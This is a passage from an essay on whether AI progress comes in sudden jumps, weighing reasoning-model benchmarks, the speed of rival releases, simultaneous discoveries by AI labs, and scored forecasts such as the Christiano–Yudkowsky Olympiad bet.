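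The later jumps look small partly because the trend is so fast. The step to reasoning models was 4.7 points on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Fable 5.2 was about six points above its trend, so the later step was slightly larger. But it equals only about five months of normal progress, compared with nine for the earlier step, because normal progress had risen from 6 points a year to 14. If a point means the same thing at 135 as at 170, which nobody can verify, the steps themselves haven't become smaller.

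## Evidence from reasoning models: the size of the step and the speed of copying

The first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, are a better test of the crowded-field argument than Go or Atari games, because we don't have to redefine the field in hindsight to decide whether it was crowded. By then several of the world's richest companies were competing to build the best language model. The new method came from a leading laboratory, and it improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, which every large developer was already working on.

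### Training on answers that a computer can check

An ordinary language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text. By 2022 researchers had found that such a model solves harder problems if it first writes out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. To make a reasoning model, developers train the model further by rewarding chains of thought that end in a correct answer. OpenAI has published few details of its method, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) fully enough for others to repeat it.

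DeepSeek started with an already trained language model and gave it problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A separate reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning and its answer in the right places. DeepSeek scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then made the text of the right attempts slightly more likely and that of the wrong ones less so, with limits on how far the model could change at once. DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, using 32 problems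 each time.

Nobody showed the model how to reason, but as training went on, its answers grew longer and it more often checked earlier steps or tried another approach.

The method needs a model that is already fairly good. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so the training has nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 2% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it once in ten tries has about an 81% chance. The starting model matters in other ways too. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the same training took one small model to about 60% on a number puzzle and another of the same size to only about 30%. The model that reached 60% already tended to check its work and backtrack before the training.

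This may explain why the method arrived when it did. If several companies' ordinary models became good enough at about the same time, they could all have started using the method then, even if somebody had thought of it years before. The quality of the starting model would then have been a shared bottleneck, much like the price of a large experiment.

### Scores before and after

Three tests allow a comparison across the main models. AIME is a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, Codeforces rates people and programs by their performance in programming contests, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The developers reported all the scores themselves. The scores for GPT-4o (OpenAI's main model at the time), o1-preview and o1 come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

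| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 808 | 51% |
| o1-preview | 45% | 1,258 | 73% |
| o1 | 74% | 1,673 | 77% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92% | 2,706 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model | 39% | 1,134 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 2,029 | 72% |

These are big gains for a single change in training. On the usual interpretation of such ratings, o1's 865-point lead on Codeforces means that it would beat GPT-4o in more than 99% of contests. OpenAI also reported that o1's mathematics score rose smoothly as the company used more computing power to train the model and as it let the model think for longer. The public saw a jump partly because OpenAI had not released any of the lower-scoring versions of o1.

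DeepSeek-V3 is a poor baseline for R1. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, provides a better comparison. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Some of that rise came abruptly about four-fifths of the way through training, after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers.

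Other abilities improved much less. R1 fixed 49% of the real software faults in a standard test, compared with 42% for V3. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that checking such fixes takes a long time, so DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on them. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests it tracks, and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Scores hardly changed on a creative-writing test and on GeoBench, in which models guess a photograph's location. These figures probably overstate the method's benefits, because test designers also prefer questions with checkable answers.

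R1-Zero's answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, and it won only 25% of its comparisons on a test of general helpfulness. Several more rounds of training, including on examples that people had rewritten, brought the finished R1 to 88%, while its science score fell slightly. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore came from the central idea, while most of the gain in helpfulness came from ordinary development work. Christiano would expect this split, though the gain in mathematics is still large for a single idea.

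### A tenfold gain in computing power

Epoch AI tried to express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It estimated how scores rise with computing power in ordinary OpenAI models, then calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much computing power for training to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to 100-fold. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computing power used to train the original models.

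The estimate is weak partly because outsiders don't know exactly which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It also ignores the cost of using the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by 10 to 20. Training and longer thinking seem to have contributed about equally to the improvement, which would make each worth roughly 3.2-fold. Users who cared about the price of an answer would therefore have seen a much smaller improvement than those who cared only about whether it was right.

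How much progress a tenfold gain represents depends on what it is compared with. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates of how fast algorithms normally improve, from a doubling of efficiency every eight months to a fourfold gain every year. At those rates, a tenfold gain equals 20 to 27 months of algorithmic progress. But developers were also increasing their computing power about fourfold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the combined gain is twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of progress from both sources. This is close to the nine-month step in Epoch AI's combined index, although the two estimates use different methods.

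Either figure is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. It is also within Christiano's allowance, which is one innovation worth a tenfold increase in model size for each important task. Developers usually increase training data along with model size, so a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain is therefore worth only about a threefold increase in size. Only the very top of Epoch AI's range reaches Christiano's figure.

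Epoch AI thought the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests. That is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about a 77-fold gain from the Transformer at 2017 budgets, although they measured text prediction rather than performance on exam questions. If their estimate is right, the larger step came when the field was much smaller.

The next step came quickly because the new training was still cheap. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power on o3's reasoning training as on o1's, four months after o1's release. No company can keep increasing computing power at that rate for long. If reasoning training starts at 10% of the cost of the original model, one tenfold increase makes it as expensive as the original, and another makes it ten times as expensive. Some of the fast progress of 2025 was therefore a one-time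 gain from moving existing budgets to reasoning training.

### Ten weeks to the first rival

Commentators at the time expected OpenAI to stay ahead for a while. *Newscard*, a commentary on the launch, said o1 gave the company "a substantial research lead". The table shows how long the main rivals took to release a reasoning model. The scores again come from the developers, who tested their models in slightly different ways.

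| Date | Developer and model | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | 0 | 45% |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | 53% |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 | 50% |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | 73% (January update) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 130 | 80% |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | 130 | 78% |
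| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | 61% |

On this test, OpenAI's public lead over the first comparable model was ten weeks. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, the same day it updated the model's safety report (OpenAI, 2024), and R1 matched it 46 days later. R1 was also free to download, so anyone with enough hardware could then run and modify a model of that class.

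OpenAI's lead didn't grow with o3, which it announced in December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 92% on AIME three weeks before the release, and an updated R1 scored 91% six weeks after it. o3's reasoning training used much more computing power than o1's, so this is some evidence that leads stayed short even when the method required more computing power.

But the table counts from OpenAI's public announcement, so the lead it shows depends partly on when OpenAI chose to announce. Its researchers had been working on the method for much longer. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve some school-level mathematics problems. If Q* was an early form of o1, as most observers assume, OpenAI's lead was closer to a year when DeepSeek released its preview. Rivals had private projects too, so nobody outside the companies can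 say how large the real gap was.

### How much of it was copying

DeepSeek published a weak version of the central technique seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In a February 2024 paper on a small mathematics model called DeepSeekMath, it described the group-scoring method that it later used for R1. Reinforcement learning modestly raised the model's score on a set of competition problems, from 47% to 52%.

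Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Both companies had found they didn't need the elaborate search procedures and step-by-step graders that many researchers believed o1 relied on.

OpenAI's announcement must still have helped. It showed that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, that the gains were big and that they kept growing with more computing power. A company that had been unsure whether to invest in the idea no longer had to guess. The training was also fast and cheap enough that a team with a good ordinary model and the right software could have fitted several attempts into ten weeks. DeepSeek has put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000, and the longest stage took a little over eight days on 512 chips. The ten-week gap therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek was already well advanced by September.

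Followers could also have copied the leader by training their models on its answers. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says DeepSeek didn't add them on purpose. These answers could have made the starting model better at mathematics, but they can't explain most of R1-Zero's later improvement, which came from rewards for right answers.

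Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals had begun sharing information to detect this kind of copying. If they get better at preventing it, future leads could be longer than those of 2024 and 2025.

Even without copying, a follower has an easier job than the leader. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability halves about every two months. At that rate, a follower would need less than a quarter as much after the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. This is one person's estimate and depends on subjective weights, but it fits with how cheaply DeepSeek caught up.

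DeepSeek's success probably came from both parallel work and encouragement from OpenAI's results. The crowded-field argument depends on the parallel work, which the timing alone can't distinguish from easy copying. DeepSeekMath is better evidence of parallel work than anything in the table, because DeepSeek published it before o1 was available to copy.

### Who saw it coming

The method had public precursors. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a small model on its own chains of thought that had reached right answers, which raised its score on school mathematics problems from about 6% to about 11%. Christiano's argument requires a weak early version like this. Newspapers also reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning, in 2023 in stories about Q* and in July 2024 in stories about its successor, code-named Strawberry. The result didn't baffle specialists. In *OpenAI "Learning to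 Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), a discussion among people who use AI to prove theorems, Jason Rute wrote within minutes of seeing the announcement that the approach was "very reminiscent" of methods that already worked in that field. But outsiders couldn't have known how well it would work at scale, because the experiments that showed this were inside OpenAI.

Investors were late to react to DeepSeek's research. On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek triggered a 17% fall in the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Nothing important about DeepSeek's research had become public that day. R1 had been available for a week, V3 and its estimated training cost of under $6 million for a month, and DeepSeek's first reasoning model for two months. Over the weekend,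 however, DeepSeek's chatbot had reached the top of Apple's download chart in the United States.

Even then, the investors may have drawn the wrong conclusion. They seem to have thought that cheaper training would reduce the demand for chips, but it can also increase demand by making more uses of AI worth paying for. Nvidia's shares recovered about half of the loss the next day, and large technology companies went on to spend more on data centres.

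The fall in Nvidia's shares supports Yudkowsky's point about slow markets better than the Evergrande example did. It weakens Christiano's argument less, because that argument depends mainly on AI developers noticing promising research, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google evidently did. But governments and the public usually learn about AI from the same sources as investors. If investors who stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars overlooked a published paper, a warning that only specialists can understand may not give society much time to prepare.

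### The two readings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the episode much as a gradualist would. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, he wrote that reasoning training was a new stage on which companies had so far spent very little, so each could make large gains for a small amount of money. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models for the moment, but he expected this to end as spending rose. The evidence fits his explanation well, though his prediction held up less well in the next round, when Google and DeepSeek matched o3's mathematics score within weeks of its release.

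Amodei attributes the short leads to low costs. If the first useful version had cost $10 billion, the same companies might have had much longer leads.

Critics of gradualism can cite Epoch AI, which called reasoning training "a major algorithmic innovation" and stressed that it needed hardly any extra training compute. The recipe is simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and OpenAI developed its version in private. Had OpenAI kept o1 secret and released only o3, the public would have seen OpenAI's AIME score go from 9% to 92% in one step. Gwern went further in a widely read comment in January 2025, suggesting that people at OpenAI might feel they had crossed a final threshold, after which each model would produce training data for a better one and the company would pull away from rivals who had always caught up before. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released their own reasoning models that same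 month.

The prediction that rivals would fall behind therefore failed almost immediately. The idea that one reasoning model could help train the next has held up better, and it fits the steeper slope that Epoch AI found for reasoning models. Gwern's mechanism seems to have sped up the whole field without giving OpenAI a lasting advantage.

Yudkowsky expected that getting past GPT-3's limitations would take a big architectural innovation. Reasoning models have essentially the same architecture as the ordinary models they come from, but a different training objective. This favours Christiano, unless one thinks that the limitations Yudkowsky had in mind are still there. The method also came from the best-known company in the field, rather than from a small team outside the mainstream, as in Yudkowsky's favourite examples.

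A gain worth one or two years of progress is too small to be the kind of jump Yudkowsky worries about, and too large to be another small improvement from a field that had already found the easy ones. If the recipe worked on any good model from 2023, hundreds of well-funded researchers overlooked a very cheap improvement for a year or more. If it needed the stronger models of 2024, they found it about as soon as they could. Applying DeepSeek's method to models from each year since 2020 would test this, and the results would be better evidence than the release dates.

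### When rivals arrive together

People often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and the telephone. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 cases and found that 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton took this to mean that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists, whoever is working on them. This supports the view that leads are short.

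Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce figures close to Merton's counts of simultaneous discoveries. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two people grab the same apple in 184 cases and three do in 61, but nobody touches 368 of the apples. A field can therefore have many simultaneous discoveries and still miss more than a third of what is within reach, so frequent simultaneous discovery is weak evidence that a field has found everything it could.

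Rivals can also make a large advance at the same time, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did when they filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

Two events in late 2026, in which AI made the discoveries, show how far apart in time rival laboratories can be when they reach a result that outsiders weren't expecting. Neither discovery was a new way of building AI, so they don't directly test whether paradigms arrive suddenly.

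The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be given values that make it true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that any method for solving it needs time that grows like 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove a group of such assumptions soon, including a stronger form of this one. Many other results relied on these assumptions.

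OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (26 October 2026) announced that the company's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n, which is impossible if the hypothesis is true. Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. Its paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), says that an internal model had found the core of the refutation on 16 October without human input, and describes the two results as independent and concurrent. Fortnow's account of that week, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that two other researchers had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

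The one-day gap exaggerates how closely the discoveries coincided, since OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to publish at once. Even so, the timing is hard to attribute to luck. In the earlier model of a race, the second of two teams would follow the first within ten days only about once in 600 races. More likely, both companies' models had recently become good enough to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for 27 years. The models had also learned from much of the same published mathematics.

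For practical purposes, the step was tiny. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. According to *Computational Complexity*, the result also gives no faster method for other famous problems such as the travelling salesman. The surprise upset a large body of theory but brought almost no lead and had no immediate effect on what computers can do.

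An earlier case shows how researchers using the same tool can make the same discovery. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers at the University of California solved the same problem in July 2026. Both had used the same OpenAI model, though in different ways. Price's analogy treats researchers as apple-pickers who choose at random, but researchers who all consult one model, or several similar ones, will tend to pursue the same ideas. Discoveries should then coincide more often, and ideas that these models tend to miss could go undiscovered.

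The second event has larger practical consequences. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers, working independently on models not yet released, had discovered that some of the encryption methods used online are weaker than people had believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods, so they had always been there. The companies had told the US government, and said the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers weren't affected.

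Outsiders can't measure the lead in this case because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In their statement, they don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. Their behaviour suggests they don't expect the lead to last long. They pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and they brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

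The public had some warning that AI was becoming good at this kind of work. More than four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened any system in use. A cryptographer who read that paper in July could reasonably have expected more serious results, but could not have predicted which systems they would affect or how soon.

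## Evidence from forecasts and bets made since 2021

If crowded research fields make progress predictable, well-informed people should be able to forecast progress in AI. Since 2021, researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have made many predictions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the predictions were.

Forecasts test whether people expected an advance, not how large it was. If a company announces two years ahead that it will switch on a computer a hundred times larger than its last one, performance may jump without surprising anybody. If progress is smooth but twice as fast as people expect, their forecasts will be badly wrong even though there was no jump.

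The way forecast errors change over time helps distinguish an unexpected jump from an underestimated rate of progress. After a jump, forecasts based on the old trend are too low by a roughly constant amount, but if people have underestimated the rate, the error keeps growing.

### Coding tools, spending and chips

In September 2021 Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. If it had reached the full $10 million in mid-2022, when GitHub began charging for an assistant that used Codex, doubling every year would have taken it to about $125 million by February 2026. That month Anthropic said that its programming tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, about 20 times as much. To reach that level from $10 million in mid-2022, revenue would have had to grow about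 4.5-fold a year.

Christiano's forecast was far too low, but the growth looks fast and continuous rather than like a single jump. The tools went from completing a line of code to working alone on long tasks, and several companies sold them at each stage. Claude Code reached $1 billion a year in revenue within about six months of its general release, which would look like a jump on a chart with one point per year. But Christiano had allowed for revenue suddenly catching up with a company's spending, and Anthropic was spending billions by then.

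Yudkowsky had refused to rule out either stagnation or a leap in coding tools. He suggested a bet in which Christiano would take the specific path he had predicted for Codex and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else". Yudkowsky would have won, but he would also have won if the tools had failed, so the result would have shown only that Christiano's path was wrong. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some figure, because a big jump in value would surprise him. They also discussed betting on whether income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but never agreed on how to measure it.

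Christiano did much better with his forecast that investment in AI would reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky had replied that such a future sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Nvidia's sales to data centres, a rough measure of spending on AI hardware, rose from about $11 billion in the year to January 2022 to about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. OpenAI and its partners then announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Yudkowsky had said observers should start to lean slightly towards Christiano at $50 billion, a tenth of that amount. This confirms the premise that large sums would be invested, but not the conclusion that progress would then be smooth.

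Christiano's worst forecast was that competitors would reduce Nvidia's markup. He thought the company was selling its chips for about ten times what they cost to make. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% three years later, so its prices went from 2.9 to four times its direct costs. Christiano had offered to compare Nvidia's shares with those of TSMC, the company that makes its chips. Between that conversation and the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times.

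The Nvidia forecast matters because it was about how long a leader can stay ahead, where the crowded-field argument should be strongest. Google, Amazon and AMD all had large budgets and strong reasons to compete, yet Nvidia stayed far ahead for years. Its advantage came largely from software that programmers already knew and from scarce manufacturing capacity, so it isn't an example of a technical jump. But it does show that several well-funded competitors can take a long time to catch up.

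### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, each problem is worth up to seven points, and a right answer without a proof earns at most one point. About 8% of contestants win gold.

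In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the same time limits as the students. Yudkowsky had given "at least 16%" that an AI would have the ability by the end of 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky offered no number. A silver or bronze medal wouldn't count.

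If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did, which counts as one "bit" of credit. If none did, Christiano's probability would have been higher by a factor of only 1.1 (92% divided by 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. One reader thought this scoring still gave the bet too much weight, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell observers to double their trust in Yudkowsky.

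He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change is surprisingly large. Doubling the odds of a 30% probability gives only 46%, so he was planning to treat the medal as slightly stronger evidence than it would be if the 16% had come entirely from Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

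Yet Christiano said in the same post that the bet was a poor test of whether progress is continuous in crowded research areas, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer, the work had little economic value, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He would have preferred to bet on something closer to the main dispute, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find a disagreement that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky pointed out that they had settled on this bet after he named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as $10 trillion of spending on training a single model.

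A program could also win a gold medal because of a lucky set of problems, as a former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition explained in the comments. Computers can solve most Olympiad geometry problems by brute-force algebra, and some years also include equations that suit a machine. In 2015, a program built for such problems might have scored 35 points without being able to attempt the hardest problem. Christiano accepted much of this and thought a lucky set of problems was the main way he might lose the bet.

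### Two gold medals in July 2025

In 2024 a specialised Google DeepMind system scored 28 of 42 points at the International Math Olympiad, enough for silver. Traders on the prediction market Manifold became confident that an AI would win gold the next year. According to a comment on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the price was 85% early in 2025. Shortly before the contest it was only 45%, perhaps partly because the available models had at first done badly on the American olympiad in March.

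OpenAI and Google DeepMind both won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (Mowshowitz) reports that each solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Both used general-purpose language models without tools. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after three former medallists marked its answers. Google DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, after Olympiad officials graded its answers (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

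This is better evidence of parallel work than the release dates of reasoning models, because both companies attempted the same problems before either could learn from the other's success. But the fixed exam date may make the companies look closer than they were. One could have been ready months earlier, and a score of five problems out of six is too coarse to show which system was better.

Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and the Manifold market resolved in December. Before the contest Christiano had written that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. His first reaction in 2021 had been that gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he put this down to people's habit of overestimating how hard the tasks in their own field are. (He had been to the Olympiad himself.)

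His forecast was further off than the 8% suggests. He had expected that an AI win would probably come from a more traditional theorem prover in an easy year, when 28 points or fewer would be enough. Instead, general language models won in a year that required 35.

Christiano's 4% forecast held up, partly because of how he worded the terms. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But his terms counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened that year, and the system failed problem 3. In 2025, problem 6 was about covering a grid with tiles, the kind of unusual combinatorics he thought language models couldn't do.

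Observers disagreed about how surprising the gold medals were. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that Google DeepMind's model had already solved a harder problem from the American olympiad in May, and that even earlier models had much of the ability they needed. A commenter in *thebayesian’s shortform* extrapolated from OpenAI's o3, which could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. Three doublings over nine months would raise that to 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. But the commenter made this calculation after the result, using a trend from software tasks and a guess at how long OpenAI had held o3 back. Counting from o3's announcement, four months before its release, would give a different answer.

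The result also surprised many people inside OpenAI, according to one of its researchers, who said that staff at a leading laboratory usually know what is possible months before anyone else (quoted in Willison 2025). In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three-person team describes a push of a couple of months, based mostly on a technique that one member, Alexander Wei, had been developing. A colleague called the technique an idea few had believed in. The team resembles Yudkowsky's small team "off to one side", but it worked inside one of the best-funded companies in the field, and a rival got the same score by a somewhat different method.

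Forecasters also misjudged how quickly AI would improve over those twelve months. Willison notes that in 2024, Google DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some problems, and people first had to translate the questions into a formal language. In 2025, its model read the questions in English and finished within the time limit. Before the 2025 contest, one forecaster had given a 70% chance of gold, but expected the specialised system to win it by working laboriously through problems that suited it.

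### FrontierMath and other scored forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd made formal predictions in August 2025 for a Forecasting Research Institute panel that compares AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events). He scored these and other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
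|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most of the panel: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
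| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | Most of the panel: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but his forecast for 2026 was still far too low. He expected AI to score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

Because test scores follow an S-shaped curve, this error is better measured in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Todd's forecast implied that the odds would rise from about 0.47 at the end of 2026 to 32 four years later, or nearly threefold a year. The actual odds rose from 0.67 to about 16 in the first nine months or so of 2026. That rise would have taken about three years at the rate his forecast implied, so progress was roughly four times as fast.

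Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of test scores as rising by a steady number of points. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

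Some forecasts were too high, and others were accurate. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

### Jumps or slopes

Most of these errors seem to come from underestimating the rate of progress. Todd explains his own errors this way, and correcting the rate improved his forecasts. The revenue and task-length forecasts were off by only about six to eight months, and results could exceed them without a sudden leap. We can't rule out a jump in FrontierMath scores between the end of 2025 and September 2026 from the scores at those two dates alone, but when scores rise from 40% to 94%, intermediate models have usually scored 60% and 80% along the way.

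An earlier case looks much more like a missed jump. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The best score at the time was about 7%, and the median forecasts were about 13% for mid-2022 and 52% for mid-2025. In June 2022 Google published Minerva, a model that scored 50%. Nearly all the progress the forecasters had expected over four years came in a single paper. Minerva was a large existing language model with further training on mathematical text, so the ingredients weren't secret, but few people had yet combined them at that scale. This fits Christiano's claim that jumps happen in neglected areas, since mathematics was still a small part of work on language models.

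Unsolved mathematical problems are the hardest case to classify. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a $1 million award for solving any of seven famous problems. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, produced by its AI, that solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

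Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. If that gap was small, steady improvement at solving problems with known answers could have brought models across it within months. AI had begun to solve minor open problems by the previous winter, so there was probably no large jump in the underlying ability. But mathematicians had less than a year between the first modest results and a famous one. For them, this was close to the pattern Yudkowsky described, in which gradual improvement has few practical consequences until it crosses a threshold.

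### Who was less surprised

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good guess.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar order in an earlier tournament. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and AI experts to forecast results on three AI tests and the Olympiad. When it checked the forecasts in 2025, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Christiano's 8% was typical of experts at the time, and Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

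Superforecasters are good at starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting cautiously. Shah argued similarly for a low starting probability of sudden change, but this method seems to work badly when progress is speeding up. In most of these cases, progress followed a steeper trend than the superforecasters expected, so their errors don't show that they would be bad at predicting jumps.

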